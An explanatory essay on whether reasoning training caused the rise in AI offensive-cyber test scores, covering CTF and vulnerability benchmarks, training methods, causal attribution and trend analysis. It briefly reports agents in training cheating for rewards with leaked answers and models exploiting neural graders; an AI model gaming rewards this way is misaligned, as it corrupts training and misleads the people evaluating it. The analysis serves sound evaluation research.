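# Reasoning training and the rival explanations for the rise in AI cyberattack scores

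## Cyber tests, reasoning models and the claim that links them

AI developers and government institutes test language models for offensive cyber skill, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks. Scores have climbed steeply since late 2024. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked this skill since 2023, keeps a set of security puzzles graded by difficulty. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, succeeded at that level 73% of the time.

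The scores rose at about the time developers adopted reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code, after working through a long chain of thought. A reasoning model is one that has had this training and writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. Many people who follow the scores credit the training with the rise. They may be right, but it is hard to tell because the same releases brought other changes, such as better software around the models and more security material in their training.

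### What the tests measure

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle that counts as solved when the solver recovers a hidden string, the flag. People have long used these puzzles for teaching and competitions. In a harmless example, the solver might receive a scrambled message and the short program that scrambled it. The solver reads the program, notices that its method is too weak, and works backwards to the original text, which contains the flag as a phrase in curly brackets. A checking program compares the phrase with the stored answer and awards 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work and a nearly correct solution earns nothing.

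*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a public test made up of 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions. Each puzzle has a written description, starter files and an evaluator that checks the answer. *Cybench* measures difficulty by first solve time, the time the first human team needed in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Many of the puzzles were too hard for the models of 2024, so the test also divides each one into subtasks, intermediate questions with their own answers, to give partial credit. Because the subtasks also guide the solver, a score with them means something different from a score without them.

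Vulnerability-reproduction tests use real software, unlike flag puzzles, which are invented to have a solution. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects and that maintainers had since repaired. The model receives a short description of a flaw and the code from before the repair (the median project has 387,491 lines), and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input has to crash the old version of the program but not the repaired one, which ties the crash to the flaw in question. The test measures whether a model can find its way through a large body of unfamiliar code and confirm a suspicion by experiment. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs roughly five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. The test is limited to memory errors, mostly in C and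 C++ programs, because automatic tools detect those reliably.

Both formats test one flaw or one puzzle at a time. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a solver attempts a multi-step attack, so it also measures whether a model can keep a plan going when later steps depend on earlier ones. AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" that imitates a corporate network and that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range as having 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones that serve as partial credit. The range is easier than a real target because the model starts with access to the network and, as AISI points out, faces no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

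A model's score on any of these tests depends partly on its token budget, the maximum amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the ranges. That is far more than fits into a model's context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, so long runs depend on compaction, which means summarising earlier work so that the model can continue past that limit. The score also depends on the number of attempts. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. The same model, with an independent one-in-ten chance of solving each task on every attempt, would score about 10% at pass@1 and about 65% at pass@10.

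AISI summarises each model's results on its puzzles as a cyber time horizon, the length of security task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) uses an 80% success rate and estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It held the token budget at 2.5 million so that old and new models remained comparable, and it acknowledges that this cap understates what the new models can do.

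### How reasoning training works

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a model fresh from its initial training on large bodies of text and put it through a loop:

1. Give the model a question with a known answer and sample several attempts. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question, each with room for 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later on.
2. Check every attempt automatically. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the stored one, or runs the model's code against a set of test cases.
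3. Turn the result into a reward. A correct answer earns points, and so does keeping to the required layout. The content of the reasoning earns nothing either way.
4. Adjust the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with further questions. DeepSeek did this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each.

The adjustment rests on a comparison within each group of attempts. If attempt *i* earns reward *r_i*, its "advantage" is

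*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training pushes the model towards the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones, with a limit on how far a single update can move it. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the question gives no push. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time. It also needs a check that is hard to fool. DeepSeek's researchers had seen models learn to exploit weaknesses in neural networks used as graders, so they did not use one to grade the reasoning tasks.

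During this training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its results, revisit steps and try other approaches, although the researchers had given it no worked examples to copy at this stage.

That model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is an unusually clean example of reasoning training. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 was also trained on selected examples and with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and most commercial reasoning models presumably had training at least as mixed.

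### From model to agent

A model on its own only produces text. To attempt a cyber test, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, prompts, memory and a loop to act in. In the scaffold that Zhang and colleagues built for Cybench, the model writes a command, the software runs it in a test environment, and the output goes into a memory that holds the last three rounds. The model then writes its next command, and the loop continues until it submits an answer or runs out of rounds. A model in such a loop is called an agent, and a cyber test always scores the agent, meaning the model and its scaffold together.

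A scaffold can supply much of the strategy. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold used at Anthropic as simple, but it has the model rank a project's files by how likely each is to contain a flaw, assigns parallel copies to different files, and has a final copy review the reports. That kind of planning would count as part of a human researcher's skill.

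### The claim at its strongest

The case for reasoning training starts with timing, because AISI dates its trend from the emergence of reasoning models in late 2024. The rival explanation that models simply got bigger is also weaker for this period. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to write, earlier gains came largely from larger models and more data, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from extra computation at the time of use and from post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models now get reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

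The skills also overlap. Carlini and colleagues describe a typical hunt for a flaw, in which the model reads code, forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong, runs the program to confirm or reject it, and repeats as necessary. DeepSeek's researchers saw similar behaviour appear during training on mathematics and code, though nobody had asked for it. Most approaches to a hard security puzzle fail, and a solver that cannot recognise a failed approach will use up its whole budget on it. Debugging an ordinary program takes the same kind of search and readiness to doubt one's first idea. According to Bengio and colleagues, the coding ability that makes a model useful to software developers can also be used to find security vulnerabilities, whether to patch or exploit them.

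A flag is also as easy to check as the result of a unit test, a small program that developers write to confirm that a piece of code works. Bengio and colleagues report that reasoning models have brought the greatest advances on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify. CTF tasks and vulnerability-reproduction tests are problems of this sort, so someone who knew how reasoning training works might well have predicted a rise in cyber scores without having seen any.

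On this view, training on mathematics and code teaches a general skill of searching, testing and correcting, which raises cyber scores even if the training includes no security tasks. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic say something similar about their own model, Mythos Preview. They write that they did not explicitly train it for its security abilities, which they attribute to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This only partly supports the view, because reasoning is one of three improvements they list, and a model's coding skill and autonomy may come as much from other kinds of training.

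### The rival explanations

Scaffolds have improved and test budgets have grown alongside the models, and either change can raise a score even if the model doesn't change. For example, Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert puzzles with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times what AISI allows when it measures time horizons.

Developers have also trained models to use tools and operate computers, which involves issuing a command, reading the result and continuing for many steps. An agent that loses track of its task after ten commands will fail a cyber range however well it reasons.

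Security-specific training is training on vulnerability finding, CTF tasks or other security work, by imitation or by reinforcement. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports gains from imitation of just 486 recorded agent runs, and it names flags as a possible reward for reinforcement. Because flags are checkable, security puzzles are a natural place for general reasoning to help, but also a natural thing to train on directly. A developer can also combine general reasoning training with security training. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement run on a mixture of cybersecurity, instruction-following and mathematics examples, and the finished model's scores alone cannot separate the effects of these ingredients.

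Larger code corpora could also explain the rise in scores. A model may learn more about how software fails if its initial training, before any reinforcement learning, includes more programs, bug reports and repairs.

Finally, some of the rise may come from contamination rather than skill. Contamination raises a score when the task or its solution was in the model's training data, or when the model could find it during the test. Competition puzzles circulate publicly, often with written solutions, and the flaws in CyberGym are also public. Zhang and colleagues chose recent puzzles to reduce this risk. Carlini and colleagues turned to flaws that nobody had yet discovered, largely because it can be hard to tell a new ability from a remembered answer when a test uses known flaws.

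### What depends on the answer

If reasoning training drives the cyber scores, the next gain in general reasoning should raise them too. A developer who trains a model to be better at mathematics should then expect it to get better at cyberattacks as well, and has reason to repeat the cyber tests after every such improvement. If security-specific training drives the scores instead, cyber skill will depend on the data developers choose, and a model that reasons better but was trained on no new security material may score about the same as its predecessor.

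The cause of the higher scores also affects whether developers could limit cyber skill by leaving security data out of training. This safeguard is promising if the data raises the scores. If general reasoning is enough, leaving the data out would achieve little, and limiting cyber skill in training would also mean limiting reasoning and coding ability, which are much of what people want these models for. Defenders would lose out too, since the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting vulnerabilities also made it better at patching them, according to Carlini and colleagues.

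## What it means to say that reasoning training caused a gain

Epidemiologists often have to work out causes from data they did not control, and one of their definitions suits AI scores well. As *Educational note* relates, MacMahon and Pugh counted an association as presumably causal when there is reason to believe that, "had the cause been altered, the effect would have changed". For a cyber test, this means comparing two scores:

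effect of reasoning training = score of the released model − score of the same model built without reasoning training

The comparison model would share everything else with the released one, including initial training, security material, scaffold and test budget. Developers rarely publish such a model, so outsiders tend to compare a release with its predecessor. If the predecessor scored 10% and the release scores 60%, the 50-point difference is the combined effect of everything the developer and the evaluator changed in between.

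*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the gain from reasoning training on mathematics and science tests rather than security tests. It compares pairs of models that might differ in little besides reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It estimates that the older model would have needed roughly ten times as much computation in its initial training to match the newer one. That estimate is reliable only if the paired models differ in little else. Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking switched off as an "upgraded version" of its predecessor, and Epoch AI had to assume that the upgrade consisted of reasoning training.

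DeepSeek's models have the advantage of a published method, but comparing them is still complicated because, as Epoch AI points out, DeepSeek-V3 had partly learned from an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports that even the base model, which had only had its initial training, was trained on a significant volume of worked reasoning in its mathematics and code data. A comparison that starts from this base model therefore measures what reinforcement learning adds to a model already trained on a lot of reasoning.

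"All else equal" also leaves open whether the comparison model should receive the same total computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that post-training used more than 10% as much computation as initial training. To test whether reasoning training raised cyber scores, researchers only need a comparison model trained without that extra computation. Using the same amount for more initial training of the comparison model would test a stronger claim, that reasoning training raised scores more than additional initial training would have.

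### Confounders, mediators and artefacts

A confounder is something that changed together with reasoning training and could itself have raised the score. A mediator is something through which reasoning training raises the score. A measurement artefact is a feature of the test that makes the score misrepresent the model's skill or how that skill changed.

A fair comparison holds confounders constant, lets mediators change and corrects for artefacts. People who confuse a confounder with a mediator may credit reasoning training with a gain that came from a better scaffold, or subtract part of the training's real effect.

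| What changed | Usual role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffold | Confounder | It can raise the score of an unchanged model |
| Larger token budget or more attempts | Confounder | The evaluator chooses them |
| Tokens the model actually uses | Mediator | Reasoning training teaches the model to work for longer |
| More code in the initial training | Confounder | The developer could have added it anyway |
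| Security-specific training | Confounder | The developer could have added it anyway |
| Tool-use training | Depends on the definition | It often takes place in the same reinforcement run |
| Contamination | Artefact | The score rises without a matching rise in skill |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Artefact | It can make a steady gain look sudden |

The two rows about tokens are easy to mix up. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that extended thinking increased its output by a further 10 to 20 times. It attributed roughly half of the improvement to reasoning training and half to the longer thinking. But if the older model could not have made good use of the extra tokens, both halves are effects of the training, and longer thinking is a mediator, meaning one of the ways the training produced the improvement. In that case, it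 would be wrong to conclude from the split that only half the gain came from reasoning training.

Older models probably could not have used the tokens as well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees with him that reinforcement learning opens up new tasks largely by letting models use longer outputs productively. It adds that some of these tasks had been out of reach at any output length. An evaluator who wants to measure the full effect of reasoning training should therefore give both models the same maximum token budget and let each use as much of it as it can. Limiting the reasoning model to its predecessor's output length would only test whether it does better per token.

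The effect of contamination can also depend on reasoning training. Training that makes an agent more persistent may make it better at finding leaked answers. The training would then raise the score, but the gain would not reflect security skill. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that agents in training tried to earn rewards by cheating, in some cases with answers that had leaked through software download services.

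*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows how a neglected difference in training can distort a comparison between models. The researchers tested 56 models on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. At equal computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice on similar questions, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests. When they gave the practice to only some of the older models, those models outscored the other older models by about the original gap.

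The newer models had apparently had more practice at the kind of question in the test. This differs from contamination, because a model can practise multiple-choice questions without ever seeing the ones in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors study the effect of a model's training date, so they treat practice as a mediator, the means by which newer models do better. For someone studying reasoning training, practice is a confounder, because which variables are confounders depends on the causal question.

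Their correction also assumes that the added practice is large enough to make earlier practice irrelevant. That is plausible for the format of a multiple-choice test, but less so for CTF tasks, where practice teaches security skills as well as the format and a model may keep learning for a long time.

### Where reasoning training ends

The comparison model lacks reasoning training, so choosing one requires deciding what counts as reasoning training. DeepSeek's recent releases show how hard that decision has become.

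DeepSeek merged V3.2's training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into a single stage of reinforcement learning. It used the same kinds of reward for reasoning and agent tasks, based on the outcome, the length of the answer and consistent use of one language. The wider effort to teach tool use supplied more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts. A version "without reasoning training" could skip the whole stage, or it could keep the agent tasks and drop the mathematics. These two versions would probably score differently on a cyber range.

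*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then, in place of the merged stage, taught the final model to match them, a method known as distillation. Judged by its last stage alone, the final model could be said to have had no reasoning training, although much of its skill came from models that had. The definition therefore has to include the training of a model's teachers. DeepSeek also added recordings of agent work at an intermediate stage before post-training, so removing the later stages would not remove all the tool-use training.

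Developers have also started to train models inside scaffolds. DeepSeek ran the reinforcement learning for V4.1-Flash in several scaffolds, including multiple versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, and the model's performance on coding tasks rose as training continued. A model may benefit more from a scaffold it has trained in than from an equally good but unfamiliar one, which makes it harder to treat the scaffold as a change separate from the training.

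The length of a model's reasoning is easier to classify, because developers now set it through training. DeepSeek gave V4.1-Flash a requested effort level from 1 to 100 with each task and subtracted a penalty for long reasoning from its reward. The penalty shrank exponentially as the requested effort rose, so the model learned to reason briefly at low settings and at length at high ones. Reasoning length is a mediator in this case because the training produced it. The effort setting an evaluator chooses is still a test condition, and it should be the same for both models when both have one.

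Reasoning training has two sensible definitions. The narrow one counts only reinforcement learning on self-contained problems, mostly in mathematics and code, that the model solves without tools. The wide one adds reinforcement learning on tasks with tools, such as repairing a program in a test environment. Tool-use training is therefore a confounder under the narrow definition but part of the cause under the wide one. Both definitions must exclude security tasks, because otherwise the claim that reasoning training raises cyber scores would be true almost by definition.

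The narrow definition is better for testing the popular claim that a general skill learned on mathematics and code carries over to security, while the wide definition is closer to what developers do. Either can work, but researchers have to choose one before measuring, because choosing afterwards lets them make the effect of reasoning training look larger or smaller.

### Causes that depend on each other

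Even with a clear definition, the causes of a gain may not have separate effects. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a case in which the gain from reinforcement learning depended on the earlier training data. The developers first concentrated on difficult standalone reasoning problems and left out tool-use data. After both models received the same introductory agent training, theirs did substantially worse than a competing Qwen model on most agent tests. Adding tool-use data to the earlier training closed much of the gap. It also made later reinforcement learning more stable and raised the performance it reached.

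An invented example shows what this does to the question of credit. Suppose that a developer adds reasoning training and a new scaffold, and that someone has managed to test all four combinations:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 10% | 20% |
| With reasoning training | 25% | 60% |

Reasoning training adds 15 points with the old scaffold (from 10% to 25%) and 40 with the new one (from 20% to 60%). The new scaffold adds 10 points without reasoning training and 35 with it. If the two effects added up, the model with both changes would score 35%. The other 25 points appear only when the changes are combined, perhaps because the new scaffold allows long plans and only a reasoning model can make them.

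The number of points credited to reasoning training depends on whether it came before or after the scaffold, even though the final model is the same either way. If reasoning training came first, it would be credited with 15 points and the scaffold with 35. If the scaffold came first, it would be credited with 10 points and reasoning training with 40.

One way out is to average over the possible orders:

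- Reasoning training: (15 + 40) / 2 = 27.5 points
- Scaffold: (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 points

These averages are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings among its members. They always add up to the total, here 50 points, and they don't depend on which cause came first. Researchers have used them before to divide up AI progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) attributes 70.6% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, two image-recognition models, to better algorithms and 29.3% to more computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the same method and finds weak evidence that computation has mattered more than algorithms since 2014.

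Averaging over orders is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but the average of 27.5 points isn't a change that anyone in the example would observe. Leaving reasoning training out of the current model would lower the score by 40 points. A developer using the old scaffold should expect reasoning training to add 15 points.

The method also needs a lot of data. Reasoning training and its six rivals make seven possible causes of higher cyber scores. Even if each cause were either present or absent, a full calculation would need scores for all 128 combinations and would average each cause's contribution over the 5,040 orders in which the causes could be added. In practice, researchers fit a statistical model to estimate scores for the untested combinations, so the shares depend on the model's assumptions.

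Those assumptions can matter a great deal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured benefit of better algorithms depends strongly on how much computation a model gets and which older method they are compared with. Two innovations whose benefits grow with scale could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, according to the paper's extrapolation. When an innovation helps large models a lot but small ones only a little, it is arbitrary whether to attribute the gain to the algorithm or to the computation.

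Asking how much of the gain would disappear without each cause doesn't avoid this problem, because the shares can add up to more than 100%. In the example, removing reasoning training takes away 40 of the 50 points, or 80% of the gain, and removing the scaffold takes away 35, or 70%, for a total of 150%. Epidemiologists know this problem well. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares of a disease attributed to several exposures can exceed 100% in total. This happens because many cases need two exposures together, so preventing either would have prevented the case.

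When causes interact, there is no single answer to how much of a gain was due to reasoning training. If reasoning training accounts for 80% of the gain, that does not mean that everything else accounts for 20%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes the same mistake in medicine, where people have taken reports that the major known risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer to mean that the other 75% is not understood. A useful figure has to include the comparison behind it, as in "40 points, given the new scaffold".

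### How a steady gain can look sudden

Cyber scores have sometimes jumped while general skill seemed to rise smoothly. Such a jump can occur without a cause specific to security, because small gains on each step of a task can compound into a large gain on the whole task. In another invented example, a task has ten steps that must all succeed. A model that manages each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes the task 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. The model's score would rise by 15 points on a test of single steps and by 49 points on the ten-step test.

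Longer tasks magnify the effect. The right-hand column below uses 32 steps, the length of AISI's corporate range, although the steps in a real range vary in difficulty and depend on one another.

| Success per step | Ten-step task | 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

On the 32-step task, a model could raise its success rate per step from 80% to 90% and seem hardly to have changed. A further rise to 95% would look like a breakthrough, though both improvements halve the failures per step. The gain from each improvement therefore also depends on the order in which they are made. If reasoning training and a new scaffold each halve the failures, whichever comes first adds about 3 percentage points and the other adds about 16.

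Part of the exaggeration comes from measuring gains in percentage points. Researchers often use log-odds instead, which for a success rate *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 50% to 55% is 0.20 in log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75. In the ten-step example, the single-step gain is 1.56 in log-odds and the whole-task gain is 2.52, which is 1.6 times as large, compared with more than three times as large in percentage points. Log-odds don't remove the rest of the exaggeration, which comes from multiplying ten probabilities.

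The choice of scale also affects how strongly two causes seem to interact. In the scaffold example, reasoning training alone triples the odds of success (from 1:9 to 1:3), and the scaffold alone multiplies them by 2.25. Multiplying the two effects on the odds predicts a score of 43%, while adding the gains in points predicts 35%. The actual score of 60% is well above both, so the interaction in this example appears on either scale. Reasoning training's averaged share of the gain is nearly the same on both scales, at 55% in points and 56% in log-odds. The computer vision study likewise found that its shares changed little when it switched to log-odds.

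Only the suddenness of the jump is an artefact. A model that finishes a ten-step attack 60% of the time really does so, and defenders should care about that number more than about success per step. But the jump alone is not evidence that the developer added security training or that reasoning training caused the gain, since anything that makes single steps more reliable, including larger models or better code data, could produce the same jump.

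All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw MMLU performance improve abruptly with model size when they used a measure that changes smoothly with the model's confidence. The improvement became less abrupt as they trained the models more on the task, which suggests that some jumps reflect what a model has been trained on.

Real agents can also notice a failure and try again, which can greatly improve their results. If the model with 80% success per step recognises every failed step and gets one fresh attempt at it, its success per step rises to 96%. It then completes the ten-step task 66% of the time, more often than the model with 95% success per step and no retries. Reasoning training might teach a model to check its work in this way, but a scaffold that tests each step and triggers a retry could produce the same score without reasoning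 training.

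## Score trends across model releases

Most arguments about reasoning training start from public test scores, which are observational data. Epidemiologists analyse such data as an interrupted time series. To study the effect of a smoking ban, for example, they fit a trend to a hospital's monthly heart-attack admissions from before the ban, extend it past the ban, and check whether later admissions depart from it.

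Cyber time horizons grow by doubling, so a suitable model is

log₂ *H*(*t*) = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*D* + *d*·(*t* − *T*)·*D*

where *H*(*t*) is the best model's horizon in month *t*, *T* is the month of the event, and *D* is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The number *b* gives the doublings per month before the event, *c* any sudden jump, and *d* the change in pace. If reasoning training raised the scores, *c* or *d* should be positive for a *T* near September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. But only scores from before the event can fix *a* and *b*. An analyst who lacks them can measure how fast horizons grow afterwards, but not how much faster that is than before.

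### The doubling times

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, measured since reasoning models appeared in late 2024 and under its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

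A series from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, goes back further. Lyptus worked with ten security professionals and measured the 50% horizon on 291 tasks, with a budget of two million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

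| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Up to that date | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

AISI made its estimates of 8 months and 4.7 months only three months apart, both more than a year after o1-preview came out, so they don't compare the pace before reasoning training with the pace after it. The February figure also starts at the event, so in the equation above it measures *b* + *d*, the pace afterwards, and doesn't show how much of that pace was new.

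The February figure is fairly reliable as a description of the period since late 2024. When AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evidence is much weaker for the longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few experts have been timed on any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Both models were clearly above the trend, but nobody knows by how much, because they failed too rarely for AISI to estimate the task length at which they would start to fail.

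The token cap affects both the scores and how fast they rise across releases, because recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI has since reported that raising the cap changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

### Where the break falls

Lyptus has scores from before 2024, so its series is the closer of the two to a true interrupted time series. Its estimates rise from 30 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to roughly three hours for the best models of February 2026, or about 8.5 doublings in seven years. At one doubling every 5.7 months, about 4.4 of those have occurred since January 2024. The other 4.1 took the previous five years, at around 14 months each, so by this rough arithmetic the pace more than doubled.

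The steeper trend starts in January 2024, about eight months before the release of o1-preview. Any models from those months count towards the faster period even though they had no reasoning training. The two published rates cannot show whether progress sped up suddenly in January, suddenly in September or gradually, because each would produce a faster average from 2024 onward.

The early pace also depends heavily on the first few measurements. If GPT-2's horizon had been 10 seconds instead of 30, horizons would have doubled about 5.7 times before 2024, roughly once every 10 months, and the speed-up would look much smaller. A change of test could easily produce a 20-second difference in the score of a 2019 model.

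An earlier study shows how uncertain those first measurements are. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) tested models from 2019 to mid-2025 on five sets of tasks that take humans between half a second and 25 hours. It found a doubling time of about five months for the whole period. A single exponential curve explained 94% of the variation in the leading models' log horizons, so these results show no break to explain. Lyptus grew out of Peters's work, as he recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, but its estimate for a similar period is 9.8 months. The two studies' estimates of the long-run pace therefore differ by a factor of about two, which is nearly as large as the change an interrupted time series would have to detect.

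Peters calls his study a rough research note and explains why its early data are thin. He could not include GPT-4 or the first Claude and Gemini models because their developers had withdrawn them. He reasonably assumed that the two oldest models would fail every CTF task, and scored them zero without running them. Their horizons come entirely from short command-line exercises, while those of recent models depend heavily on CTF tasks, so the two ends of the trend line reflect rather different skills. He also ran each model only once per task and estimated most of the human times with the help of an AI model. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3, which he attributes mostly to noise.

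AISI's puzzle results have a similar gap. AISI has scores on the two easier levels for models going back to November 2022, but current models solve nearly all of those tasks. On the two harder levels, where current models' scores still differ, it plots results only from August 2025 onwards, almost a year after o1-preview. Its comparison of models on The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate range, includes only one model from before reasoning training, GPT-4o. AISI ran GPT-4o with at most 10 million tokens per attempt and gave the newest models 100 million.

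An interrupted time series is also more convincing when it includes a comparison group that was not exposed to the event, such as hospitals in a region without the smoking ban. AISI's curve has no such group because it is fitted to the most capable models at each date, and since late 2024 those have been reasoning models. The curve therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effects of other changes leading developers made at about the same time, such as training on agent tasks.

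### From 27% to 76% in three months

A jump between two releases can be easier to examine than a trend because the developer may have published what changed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on its CTF tasks in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. GPT-5 was already a reasoning model, so the introduction of reasoning training cannot explain the increase. More reasoning training might, but OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning either model received.

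Several other things changed with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming work. According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI built it on an updated reasoning model trained on agent tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use. OpenAI then trained it on everyday engineering work such as code review. It was also OpenAI's first model with built-in training in compaction, which lets a model work across multiple context windows, and OpenAI allowed it up to 10 context windows per attempt in the cyber tests. Any gain from compaction would therefore reflect both the model's training and the more generous test conditions.

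OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to the model's ability to work for longer. Cyber tasks require trying many approaches, and the commands produce long logs that fill the context window.

It is less clear that the two scores come from the same test. OpenAI rebuilt its CTF collection in July 2025, just before GPT-5, so it probably tested both models on much the same puzzles. For the newer model, OpenAI ran 16 attempts per puzzle on a Linux machine with standard security tools and reported pass@12. It compared the result with those of its earlier models, which suggests that it measured them the same way. But the system card does not state that GPT-5's result came from the same version of the puzzle set, the same scaffold or the same number of attempts. GPT-5 also lacked the training that would have let it use ten context windows as well as the newer model could.

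Even if the tests were identical, the jump in pass@12 from 27% to 76% would be hard to interpret because pass@12 doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, those scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of 2.6% and 11%. If each model instead solved some puzzles every time and the rest never, its single-attempt rate would equal its pass@12. The average gain per attempt could therefore have been under 10 percentage points or close to 50.

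Two outside organisations tested the same model and found far less improvement. Irregular, a security company, gave it 41 offensive challenges. METR, a research non-profit, measured its time horizon on software tasks. The system card reports both results, along with those from OpenAI's own cyber ranges.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Use of compaction by the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
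| OpenAI's CTF tasks | 27% | 76% | Up to 10 context windows |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges with results for both | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Up to 10 context windows |
| Irregular's challenges | 29 of 41 | 26 of 41 | Not fully used |
| METR's 50% horizon, software tasks | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 42 min | Tried, with no significant benefit |

Irregular found the newer model about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less so. The newer model solved nine of the 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. Irregular had the software for compaction but too little time to experiment with it. If the extra training had made the model much better at security overall, some of that improvement should have appeared in Irregular's results anyway. It seems more likely that most of the jump came from compaction and the additional text it allowed.

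That conclusion is still uncertain. Irregular used different challenges from OpenAI, and a model trained to rely on compaction may do worse than usual without it. METR tried compaction and saw no significant benefit, but its tasks are in software engineering and may not fill a context window as quickly.

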